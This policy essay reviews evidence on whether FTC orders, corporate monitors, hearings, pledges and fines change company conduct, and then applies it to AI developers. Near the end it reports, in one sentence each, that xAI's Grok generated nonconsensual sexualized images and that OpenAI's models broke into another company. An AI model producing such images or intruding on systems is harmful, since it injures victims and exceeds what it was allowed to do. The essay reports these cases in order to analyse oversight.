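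California is considering stricter rules. In early December, Bonta and a state senator proposed a bill to slow the development of the most advanced AI through what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) called "speed limits".

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on January 3, 2027, and gain the power to issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the investigations that lawmakers have said they will pursue. It covers AI companies, data centers and ties between the White House and the industry, but the late November entries mostly concern the chipmaker Nvidia and export controls. Nuala O'Connor, an AI governance expert quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), sees support in both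 parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing.

A hearing with OpenAI's executives would be most useful if the committee first subpoenaed records of the more than 80 incidents. Members in 2027 could then ask what the company's models did and how its staff responded, whereas senators in 2023 mainly had Altman's views on what the law should be.

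## What studies of many firms have found

Nobody can observe how Meta, Google and the other companies discussed so far would have acted without the order or the hearing. Researchers who study many organizations can compare those that faced a particular kind of pressure with similar ones that did not.

The most relevant evidence concerns corporate monitors, outsiders appointed under a settlement to check and report on a company's reforms. Violations fell while the monitors were there and rose again after they left. The evidence is mixed on hearings and mostly discouraging on voluntary pledges. Few of the firms in these studies are technology platforms.

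### What happens when the monitor leaves

Federal prosecutors often settle with a large company because a conviction could hurt employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. In a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, they agree not to pursue criminal charges while the company pays a penalty, cooperates and reforms itself. The average agreement lasts two and a half years. Some agreements also require the company to pay for a monitor who reports to the government. A monitor usually has far more access and authority than the assessors who reviewed Facebook's and Google's privacy programs in the 2010s, so if temporary supervision can permanently reform a company, a monitored agreement should do it.

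Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, examined 193 of these agreements, which publicly listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019. Fifty-nine of them, just under a third, required a monitor. The researchers tracked the companies' conduct using a database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. It listed 8,820 violations by these companies over 20 years, an average of 46 each.

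They used difference-in-differences, the same method as the study of YouTube's children's channels. Suppose violations fell from ten a year to seven at monitored companies, and from ten to nine at companies with similar agreements but no monitor. They would attribute a drop of one to the agreement and the other two to the monitor.

Gallo and colleagues found that monitored companies committed 18–25% fewer violations than unmonitored ones while the monitor was present. After the monitor left, the difference largely disappeared. The table shows their main estimates, converted to percentages. Its last three rows compare companies whose agreements imposed a particular duty with those whose agreements did not.

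| What the agreement required | Violations while it was in force | Violations after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor | 18–25% fewer | 3–10% fewer, too uncertain to distinguish from no change |
| Closer supervision by the board | 23% fewer | 13% fewer, too uncertain to distinguish from no change |
| Changes to the board itself | 19% fewer | 15% fewer, a borderline result |
| Changes to accounting methods or internal controls | 26% fewer | 26% fewer |

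The study therefore doesn't rule out a small lasting benefit from monitors, but a large one is unlikely. The last two rows are more encouraging, because changes to a company's board and accounting seem to have outlasted the agreements that required them, whether or not the company also had a monitor. But prosecutors did not assign these duties at random, so the companies that received them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

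The benefit during the monitor's stay was also small in absolute terms. The paper estimates 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but it seems to apply the percentage reduction to all 20 years of violations. The average monitor stayed for 31 months. At the average rate, a company would commit about six violations in that time, so a monitor would prevent one or two.

### Why the effect might fade

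A monitor's main job is to make sure a company has a working ethics and compliance program. To see whether attitudes changed, Gallo and colleagues analyzed executives' answers to questions on investor calls. Executives at monitored companies used words related to ethics and compliance 24–28% more while the monitor was present.

The researchers concluded that this commitment also faded, but their figures don't clearly support that. The estimates for the years after the monitor left are slightly higher than those for the monitor's stay, though less certain. Executives may have kept talking about compliance after their companies' violations returned to the old level, which would make the talk a poor guide to conduct.

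Monitors who had done the job before, and those who stayed longer, left more lasting changes in how executives talked. The researchers found no similar effect on violations, but with only 59 monitors they could easily have missed one. The findings slightly support long supervision such as the five-year audit in Meta's settlement with the states, which will last about twice as long as the average monitor stayed.

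Cost may explain why companies relax afterward. The researchers estimated that a typical monitor and supporting team cost $30 million to $50 million, or about 2% of an average company's yearly profit. Monitored companies also seemed to become less innovative. In the years after the monitor left, the market value of their new patents was 56% lower, relative to companies without a monitor. This result is only borderline statistically significant, and the companies may have dropped some risky projects that deserved to be dropped. But if managers believe that strict compliance slows them down, they have a reason to loosen it after the monitor leaves.

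### Did the monitors cause the drop?

Prosecutors tend to assign monitors in the worse cases. Companies with larger penalties were more likely to get one, while those that had reported their own misconduct were about 20 percentage points less likely. A company in serious trouble might reform without a monitor, and if it had one, the monitor would get credit for the company's own efforts.

Violations followed similar trends in both groups before the agreements. The later drop in violations remained about as large when the researchers compared only companies of similar size with similar penalties and boards. It also remained when they matched companies by the wording of their agreements, though that result was less certain. They calculated that unmeasured differences between the groups would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect.

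The timing also supports the researchers' conclusion, because a company reforming for its own reasons would have little cause to stop just as the monitor left. Monitors usually leave when the agreement ends, and the threat of prosecution ends then too, but companies without a monitor also lose that threat when their agreements end.

A more serious problem is that the database records only violations that an agency caught and penalized. Agencies may pay less attention to a company that already has a monitor, which would make its record look better without its conduct changing. Gallo and colleagues checked this using Environmental Protection Agency inspections and found no statistically significant difference.

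That test is weaker than it seems. Among companies the agency inspected at least once, monitored companies had roughly 23% fewer inspections while the monitor was in place, a drop about as large as the one in violations. This estimate is very uncertain, and the difference could be due to chance. Inspections also stayed nearly as low after the monitors left, so fewer inspections can't easily explain why violations rose again, but they may explain part of the initial fall.

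Monitors can also make a company's record look worse by finding problems that would otherwise have gone undetected. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, a monitor appointed after a securities fraud case uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job. Meta's privacy assessor had a similar effect.

The results may not apply well to technology platforms. Only 17 of the 193 agreements involved "business equipment" companies, a category that includes computer and software firms, and another six involved telephone and television companies. Banks and other financial firms signed 49, and healthcare companies signed 37. The most common offense in the agreements was bribery of foreign officials. More than 60% of the violations the researchers counted concerned employment or the environment, and only 4% concerned consumer protection. A company could therefore have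 greatly improved its handling of users' data without changing its violation count much.

### How often companies offend again

In October 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. In the monitor study's sample, 21% of the agreements involved a company with an earlier violation of the same type. Both figures measure how many companies reaching a settlement had offended before. A better test of whether settlements work would be the share of settling companies that offend again, which these figures don't measure.

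The rate of repeat offending depends heavily on what counts as a repeat offense. *99 antitrust problems*, a 2026 review by the lawyers Ratner and Madiraju, describes a dispute over how many companies in price-fixing cartels were repeat offenders. Using cases from 1990 to 2009, an academic researcher calculated that 18% were. The Justice Department replied that under its definition there had been none in the United States between 1999 and 2009.

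The researcher, John Connor, counted any second conviction for cartel conduct, wherever and whenever the first had occurred. When a company changed hands, he also counted its past violations against the new owner. The Justice Department counted only companies that had been punished in the United States and then broke the law there again within about ten years. Its definition makes sense for judging whether punishment works, since only a company that has been punished can show whether punishment changed its behavior. But the definition can leave out a large company that offends in another country or is caught for several old cartels at once.

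The number of repeat offenses attributed to a technology company can depend heavily on what is counted, as Google's record shows. Google has broken an FTC order once, judging only by the penalties the FTC has imposed under that order. Including its settlements with the states over location tracking would make it a repeat offender several times over.

Counts of repeat offenders miss offenses that nobody detects. Ratner and Madiraju cite research suggesting that authorities in the United States and Europe catch fewer than 20% of cartels. If each cartel has a one-in-five chance of discovery, a company that joins two has a one-in-25 chance of getting caught for both. The true rate of repeat offending could therefore be much higher than the official one.

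The two lawyers work for a firm that sues cartels, so they have an interest in tougher enforcement, but some of their examples are hard to dismiss. A vitamin cartel in the 1990s earned its members nearly $10 billion in profit, and they paid nearly $5 billion in American fines and civil settlements. European guidelines let officials add up to 100% to a company's fine for each earlier offense, but in practice they have added only 50–90%. A company that can keep half the profit from breaking the law has little financial reason to stop, even if it has a compliance program.

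### Single tools and combinations

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of earlier studies of corporate crime deterrence. Passing a law or imposing a penalty did not reliably reduce offending by itself. Regular inspections looked more promising, especially when inspectors also taught companies how to comply. Programs that used several tools together reduced offending most consistently.

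This fits the history of game stores, which kept selling violent games to teenagers until the FTC's public tests and the prospect of fines reinforced the industry's own rule. It is also a reason to be careful about judging any tool by itself, since a penalty that does little alone may make inspections more effective. But researchers who study combinations can rarely tell which tool was responsible for an improvement. Governments may also combine tools mainly on the problems they care most about, so the extra attention could explain some of the improvement.

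### What investors make of hearings

Nobody seems to have done a large study of whether companies become safer after their executives testify to Congress. Researchers have instead studied share prices, which are much easier to measure. They estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved on the day of the hearing, based on the rest of the market, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the hearing's effect.

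*A source of new information?* applied this method to 99 listed companies whose representatives testified in 117 hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005. Share prices fell slightly on average. They fell most for politically sensitive companies and for hearings in the Senate. Even with all the unfavorable conditions combined, the drop was at most 1.6%, about half of a typical daily movement in the shares.

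A later study reached the opposite conclusion. Jason Ridge and three other management researchers examined 622 appearances by representatives of Fortune 500 companies between 2004 and 2014. According to Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019), investors generally reacted favorably, and more so when the witness was a chief executive or spoke for a long time. The gains were larger when the company faced a high risk of regulation and when the members of Congress were hostile.

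The researchers interpret an invitation to testify as a sign of political influence. They also suggest that investors who look closely at a hostile hearing are often reassured that the company will survive it. Ridge advised companies to announce their testimony in advance, according to the University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds*.

The studies covered different companies and mostly different years, which may explain why their results disagree. The earlier one included only hearings on business regulation, where a company may have more to lose. The later one covered only very large companies, which are better able to influence a bill.

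Both studies measure how investors expect profits to change and don't measure effects on the people who use a company's products. A share price might fall because investors expect costly safety reforms, or because a chief executive performed badly and customers may leave. It might rise because the company has already fixed the problem or because Congress clearly won't act. The studies do suggest that investors rarely see testimony as a serious financial threat. If so, an executive who mainly cares about the share price would have little reason to change a profitable product because of a hearing.

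### Do hearings change federal agencies?

Two studies have measured how conduct changed after congressional hearings, but both examined federal agencies, not companies. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 criticisms of agencies made between 1991 and 2012 by inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and the editorial pages of two newspapers. For each criticism, he checked whether Congress held a hearing on the subject within a year, and whether a similar criticism appeared in the year after that.

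He then paired each problem that received a hearing with one that did not. The two problems in a pair concerned the same subject during the same two-year Congress, had received similar press attention, and were similar in the politics of the agency and the committee. Problems came back 33.3% of the time after a hearing and 40.9% of the time without one, a relative reduction of 18.5%. For the most politically prominent problems, the estimated reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance.

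One of Feinstein's examples shows both outcomes. In 2000, after Firestone tire failures had caused more than 100 deaths, Congress told the federal road safety agency to build a system for spotting dangerous defects and to require tire-pressure warnings in new cars. The agency fell behind on both, and a House subcommittee criticized it at a hearing in 2002. The agency completed the first phase of the defect system within nine months of the hearing. But after two and a half years, it still had no valid rule on tire-pressure warnings, partly because a court had thrown out its first version as too weak.

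The study followed each problem for only about a year after the period in which a hearing could occur, so it can't show whether improvements lasted. It also measures criticism, which may fade because an agency fixed the problem or because critics turned to other issues.

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) used a more direct measure, the share of an agency's payments that were improper. An improper payment is one the agency should not have made, such as unemployment benefits sent to a fraudster, or one for the wrong amount. Auditors estimate the rate by checking a sample of payments. Both parties want this rate to be lower, so there is little dispute about what counts as success.

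Ban and Hill found that after an agency's officials testified about improper payments, the agency's improper payment rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year. When they examined individual programs instead of whole agencies, the fall was about 0.17 points a year. The average program's rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite dozens of hearings. One highway program made $697 million in improper payments in 2021. Ban and Hill calculated that a fall of 0.2 points in its rate would save about $99 million and leave almost $600 million in improper payments.

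The estimated size of the effect depends on the method. An analysis based on a single lasting change after a hearing showed a much larger drop of 1.5 points. Another, designed to avoid a known bias in studies of this kind, showed no substantial effect, though its estimates were very uncertain.

Measured error rates seemed to rise in the year of a hearing, probably because officials started looking harder for errors, and then to fall in the second, third and fourth years. If that pattern is real, the hearings started slow repairs to payment systems, and the benefit lasted after the committee moved on to other subjects.

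These findings transfer only partly to companies, for several reasons:

- Congress controls an agency's budget and legal powers. Feinstein argues that hearings work largely because of an implied threat of legislation, and found that committees were more likely to hold one when that threat was credible. That threat is weaker against social media companies, because Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on a law for them.
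- Officials gain nothing from improper payments, whereas a technology company may earn money from the feature that senators want it to change.
- Government auditors report on agencies every year, and officials can expect to face the same committee again. A company may not have to answer questions from that committee for years, and outsiders often can't check what it did in the meantime.

The effects on companies are therefore probably smaller unless a hearing comes with a serious bill or an active regulator. Still, the studies suggest that hearings have some effect. They also suggest that a committee should keep tracking the same measure after a hearing ends.

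### When an industry regulates itself

The best-known study of an industry pledge is about the chemical industry. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association created a program called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years, the program had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

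*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government records of toxic releases to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies over roughly the program's first seven years. Members did not improve faster than the others, and by some measures they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that unless such a program can punish its members, it tends to attract companies that want its good reputation without doing the work.

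Comparing members with outsiders would miss any improvement the program prompted across the whole industry, including at companies that never joined. But it's hard to explain why members would then lag behind. The video game industry's ratings board avoided some of this problem because it could fine publishers and because large stores refused to stock unrated games.

A weak pledge can still reduce support for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told some participants that companies had adopted a voluntary environmental program, then asked what the government should do. Even fairly modest programs made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

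This may not be a bad outcome if a voluntary program solves most of the problem, since that leaves less for a law to do. It does harm when companies break the promises that reassured people, as seems to have happened with Responsible Care. Experiments of this kind also measure opinions formed in a few minutes, while a real bill attracts lobbying, news coverage and sometimes a disaster that changes people's minds. AI developers had been making safety pledges to governments for two years when California passed its law on frontier models in 2025, so pledges don't always prevent legislation. The pledges may still have weakened or delayed that law, but an experiment can't show whether they did.

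## What separates the changes that lasted from those that faded

The changes that have lasted longest are mostly ones that outsiders can see and that a company built into its products or cash registers once, so nobody had to keep arguing for them. Each percentage in the table below shows a payment as a share of the company's revenue in the last full year before the payment.

| Case | Tool | How specific was the duty? | Who checked? | Payment | Did rivals have the same duty? | What lasted |
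|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games, from 1993 | Hearings and a threatened bill | Very, once stores agreed to refuse sales | FTC shoppers until 2012, then the industry | None from stores | Yes, at most big chains | Chains refused 87% of teenagers in 2012 |
| Google, 2011 | FTC order | General program and a ban on deception | Paid assessor | $22.5 million (0.06%) | No | Product reviews, but also several expensive cases |
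| Twitter, 2011 | FTC order | General program and a ban on deception | Paid assessor | $150 million in 2022 (3%) | No | Little that outsiders could confirm |
| Facebook, 2012 | FTC order | Mostly general | Paid assessor | $5 billion in 2019 (9%) | No | Apps took friends' data for years afterward |
| YouTube, 2019 | Settlement order | Specific label for children's videos | Anyone can look | $170 million (0.1%) | No | Label still in use in 2026 |
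| TikTok, 2019 | Court order | Mostly to obey COPPA | Almost nobody | $5.7 million (revenue not public) | Yes, under COPPA | Alleged violations almost from the start |
| Facebook, 2020 | FTC order | General program with specific steps | Assessor under stricter rules | None so far | No | A large program whose effect is disputed |
| Twitter, 2022 | FTC order | General program with specific controls | Assessor and FTC questioning | None so far | No | Program collapsed in 2022 and was apparently rebuilt by 2025 |
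| Instagram, 2021–2024 | Hearings and promises | Varied | Outside testers | None | No | Private accounts stayed, Take a Break vanished |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Federal review and a hearing | Often specific, never binding | Mostly Microsoft | None | No | Automatic key replacement, by Microsoft's account |
| Chatbots, 2025 | Lawsuits, a hearing and promises | Varied | Outside testers | No government penalty | Only under newer state laws | Character.AI's limits on minors, though no order binds its buyer to keep them |
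| Frontier AI, from 2023 | Pledges | Mostly general, on each company's terms | Nobody at first | None | Similar pledges, not binding | Safety reports, some of them late; weaker promises to pause |
| Meta, 2026 | Court judgment | Very | Auditor chosen with the states | $12.7 billion guaranteed (6%) | No | Too early to tell |

Some visible changes still faded. Testers could see that Take a Break was gone, but the feature was optional and no order required Meta to keep it. Stores' age checks, YouTube's label and Instagram's private accounts apply by default, so they are harder to drop quietly.

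The size of a company's payment predicts little about whether a change will last. Game stores paid nothing and mostly changed, while Facebook paid 9% of a year's revenue and people still argue about the result. Applying the same rule to every competitor isn't enough to make a change last, since TikTok's order mostly repeated a law that already applied to its rivals. Competition seems to matter most when a company expects to lose users or time to rivals by complying. AI developers gave that reason for weakening their promises to pause, and Meta made its stricter time limits depend on Google and TikTok.

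Some of this pattern may come from what outsiders can measure. A privacy program's successes are mostly hidden, so general duties may have achieved more than the table shows. Officials also tend to write precise duties for problems that are easy to fix, and those fixes might last under almost any order. Four of the thirteen rows are about Meta, so the rows aren't independent tests.

### When breaking the rule still pays

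A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If the chance of paying is one in five, the fine has to be more than five times the gain.

The next table shows the largest gain that each of three real payments would have canceled out. The calculation assumes that the company is indifferent to risk and loses nothing else, such as customers or legal fees. Nobody knows how often privacy violations are caught, so the one-in-five chance of being caught comes from research on price-fixing cartels, where it is an upper estimate. The calculation for Meta uses roughly $10 billion, the value today of its ten guaranteed installments. Revenue in the year before each payment was about $38 billion for Google, $56 billion for Facebook and $200 billion for Meta.

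| Payment | Size | Equivalent in revenue | Gain it cancels if the company is certain to pay | Gain it cancels at a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | $22.5 million | 5 hours | $22.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion | 33 days | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Meta, 2026 | $10 billion | 18 days | $10 billion | $2 billion |

On these assumptions, any violation worth more than $1 billion to Facebook would have been worth the financial risk. Developers took data about users' friends for about six years under the 2012 order, so the threshold works out to roughly $170 million a year, or 0.3% of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

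A company's revenue shows how easily it can pay a fine, not how much it gained from the conduct. Google's Safari workaround was brief and affected one browser, so the $22.5 million fine may well have exceeded what Google earned from it. Without a good estimate of the gain in any of these cases, comparing fines with revenue can't show whether a particular fine was too small.

A company's first deception under the FTC Act normally brings no fine. In the Georgetown University paper *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) add that a 2021 Supreme Court ruling took away one of the FTC's main ways to recover a company's illegal profits through the courts. They think companies can rationally bet that no enforcer will ever pursue them.

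A company is penalized for a violation only if a regulator both detects it and acts on it. *Follow-up Enforcement* (Jennings, 2021) cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen of companies that had signed deferred or non-prosecution agreements. Thirty-eight later faced another criminal enforcement action, but only seven faced consequences for breaching the earlier agreement. If regulators detect half of all violations and punish a fifth of those, a violation has a one-in-ten chance of being punished.

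Raising the chance of catching a violation from 20% to 80% deters as much as quadrupling the fine, and it may cost the government less. The FTC raised that chance for game stores by sending teenagers to try to buy M-rated games. Violations are also easier to catch when a duty is easy to test, as with YouTube's label for children's videos.

### Orders after a change of government

The chance of punishment also depends on who runs the agency. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all of the agency's final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) identifies this as the FTC's first action under the instruction, and notes that the agency rarely cancels an order unless the company asks.

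The case began in September 2024 as part of what the law firm Reed Smith describes as a sweep against five companies. Rytr's service could write customer reviews, and the complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The order became final that December and banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the complaint against Rytr never described a violation. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, but Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or even that anyone had published a generated review. It also failed to show the substantial injury that an unfairness case requires. The FTC reasoned that if Rytr had broken no law, the original order protected nobody,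 so any burden it placed on AI was undue. The decision does not estimate how large that burden was.

The legal argument is serious, and two commissioners had made it in dissent before the AI Action Plan existed. The 2024 majority answered that a service producing detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input had almost no legitimate use. The order lasted just over a year. By December 2025 the evidence was the same, but the commission had a new majority and one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, was its chairman.

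The FTC has used similar reasoning outside AI. After finding the complaint deficient, it set aside a merger order against Exxon that restricted the employment of one man, Mr. Sheffield. The commissioners approved that decision 3–0, and Exxon, like Rytr, consented.

X's pending petition cites the same White House plan, although X's order concerns privacy and security. The reasoning in Rytr is hard to apply to X, because the FTC would have to find that Twitter's use of security phone numbers was lawful or that the order is no longer needed. X Corp. argues both. It also argues that releasing X from its order would not require the FTC to reconsider Meta's, because Meta's alleged conduct was worse.

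Supporters of the petition also worry about free speech. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) warned that officials could use a long-lasting order to pressure a company into suppressing lawful posts. The FTC's demand for journalists' names makes that concern hard to dismiss.

The senators opposing the petition replied that the order regulates what X does with data, not what it publishes. Their letter, from the Office of Senator Markey, quotes the two Republican commissioners who approved the order in 2022 as calling it an "excellent settlement". The senators also cited sexualized images of women and children that Grok, xAI's model, had generated without consent as a reason for more oversight. The California Business and Consumer Services Agency (2026) said that ending the order could look like a politically motivated pardon.

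A court can make an order harder to abandon. Two commissioners were enough to cancel Rytr's order, but the Justice Department had to persuade a judge to end TikTok's and so far has failed. Dozens of state attorneys general from both parties also protect Meta's 2026 judgment, and they won't all leave office at once. But the FTC's power to reopen its own orders also lets later commissioners tighten them, as they tried to do with Meta, so moving every order into court would have a drawback.

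### Proposals for better orders

Rohit Chopra, who dissented from the 2019 Facebook settlement, wants regulators to change the businesses of repeat offenders. His proposals, set out in The Regulatory Review's *Seeking Structural Remedies for Corporate Recidivists* (2022) while he was director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, include limiting a company's growth, banning it from particular lines of business and forcing it to sell product lines. He argued that after Wells Fargo employees opened accounts customers had not requested, the bank took more notice of a growth cap imposed by the Federal Reserve than of a $100 million fine.

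Under a growth cap, a company loses more for every month it fails to reform, and regulators don't have to calculate its illegal gain. But a cap is a blunt remedy. Regulators can limit a bank's balance sheet, but they would have to choose what to cap at a social network, and a limit on users could keep out people whom the violation never affected. The CFPB's statute expressly allows limits on a company's activities, but other agencies may need new powers from Congress.

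Chopra would also penalize individuals, through lifetime bans from an industry and the recovery of past pay. He suggests holding back executives' pay for longer and using that money first to cover fines. Under an ordinary settlement, shareholders bear most of the cost, while the executive who approved the violation may keep the bonus it produced.

Cohen and colleagues go further and would let agencies charge middle managers and investors as well as chief executives, if they knowingly helped design an unlawful business. They exclude junior engineers who make innocent mistakes and managers whose superiors overruled them. Their main proposal for products works like a recall:

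1. An agency finds that a feature breaks the law.
2. The company proposes a redesign.
3. The agency accepts or rejects the plan.
4. If the company can't produce an acceptable one, the agency can take the product off the market.

Cohen and colleagues would also require all but the smallest companies to keep "diff maps", records of how each policy became code and where the two differ. A good diff map might have shown that Facebook's three-month limit on apps did not fully work. They admit that the maps would often be expensive and that some companies would treat them as a formality. Personal liability could make that worse, since a manager who might face charges has a reason to write less down. Former employees say Meta restricted research after Haugen's leak for a similar reason.

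Jennings focuses on when the company gets its reward. Enforcers now usually lower the penalty at settlement in return for promised reforms, and the company keeps the reduction whether or not the reforms work. Taking it back later is difficult because enforcers prefer new cases, and the usual sanction, reviving the original charges, is so severe that they hesitate to use it. He proposes that the enforcer and the company set objectives together, and that the company look for the causes of the violation, adjust its reforms, and receive credit only for results it can demonstrate.

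Under this approach, Meta's settlement with the states might have reduced later installments only if the auditor found that the night block worked. That would have given Meta a continuing financial reason to run it well. The difficulty is choosing a result that the company can't manipulate the way it could manipulate a target for response times.

Those arguing for shorter orders are mainly lawyers for the companies that sign them. John Villafranco, who defends companies before the FTC, proposed terms of five to ten years in the Bloomberg Law article on twenty-year orders. He counted at least 21 FTC actions from January 2018 to May 2025 against people or companies already under one of its consumer protection orders. Twelve came within five years of the order and 17 within ten. Other agencies use much shorter terms, and he found that 86% of the CFPB's orders from a recent two-year period end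 after five years.

His examples of outdated duties are persuasive. A 2004 order required AOL to get customers' consent by first-class mail, and AOL withdrew a request to use electronic consent after learning that the FTC would refuse. But in his count, nine of the 21 actions, or 43%, came after the fifth year. The actions against Facebook, Twitter and TikTok did too, and Twitter's came after the eleventh year. The FTC may also examine old orders less often, which would make late violations look rarer than they are.

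*Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (Villafranco, 2026), a later comment on X's petition, recommended a ten-year default with separate end dates for particular duties. This version is more convincing because a rule about postal mail can expire long before a ban on lying about privacy. Combined with Jennings's idea, it could let a company earn an early release by passing independent tests. In the studies of corporate monitors, violations rose again once the monitors left, which is a reason to keep some testing after the release.

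In *Reforming the Federal Trade Commission through better process*, Struble instead proposes that Congress restrict consent decrees so that the FTC takes more cases to trial. Courts would then clarify what the law requires, which they never did for Facebook's 2012 order. But trials take years, and the FTC would probably bring fewer cases.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

A frontier AI developer is tempted to skimp on safeguards for much the same reasons Facebook was. A safeguard costs money or delays a product, and most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. Developers' early pledges also resembled the weaker orders in the table, and developers again did best at keeping the parts that outsiders could see.

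The new laws correct some of this. California's SB 53 applies to all large developers, which partly answers the complaint that a careful company will lose to a careless one, though foreign competitors may be harder to reach. But its maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, which a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns in less than an hour. Even if the fine were certain, it would not outweigh the value of releasing an important model a day early, unless a court counted many violations. The European Union's maximum penalty is a more serious threat because it is far larger.

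Political support is harder to maintain for AI safety than for game ratings, because the White House's stated policy is to remove burdens on AI. Several states and the EU now have their own rules, so no single election can end them all, but Congress could override the state laws.

The comparison starts to fail because AI models change so quickly. Stores could leave a register prompt switched on for decades, whereas an AI developer has to test and protect each new model, often within months of the last one. The company therefore has to decide again each time whether to keep a safeguard. More than five years passed between TikTok's order and the lawsuit over it, and an AI order enforced that slowly would concern models that nobody used anymore. Precise technical duties would also become outdated much sooner than they do in privacy orders.

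Consent orders have a deeper problem with severe harm, because they correct a company after it has harmed people. That delay is tolerable for a misleading privacy setting, but if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, no later order could undo the deaths and no fine could match them. Even with perfect detection, a developer worth $500 billion that risks $2 trillion in damage can lose at most a quarter of the damage it might cause. For harms on that scale, rules have to apply before training or release. Recalling a model after release wouldn't always work, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

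Because there are only a few leading developers, a regulator could bind them all at once and put inspectors in them far more easily than in thousands of stores. But governments also depend on these few companies for military and economic reasons, so they would find it hard to credibly threaten a growth cap or a ban. Researchers will also have too few companies to compare to tell whether a rule worked.

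The hardest problem to solve is the lack of an agreed measure of safety. The FTC could report that 13% of teenagers bought a game, and everyone understood what a lower number meant. OpenAI and its critics could not agree on whether OpenAI's models had reached the company's own "Critical" level, even after those models broke into another company. Regulators can still require things an inspector can check, such as isolating test systems from the internet, protecting model weights and reporting incidents on time. But a developer could pass all those checks and still release a model with a danger nobody had thought to test for.
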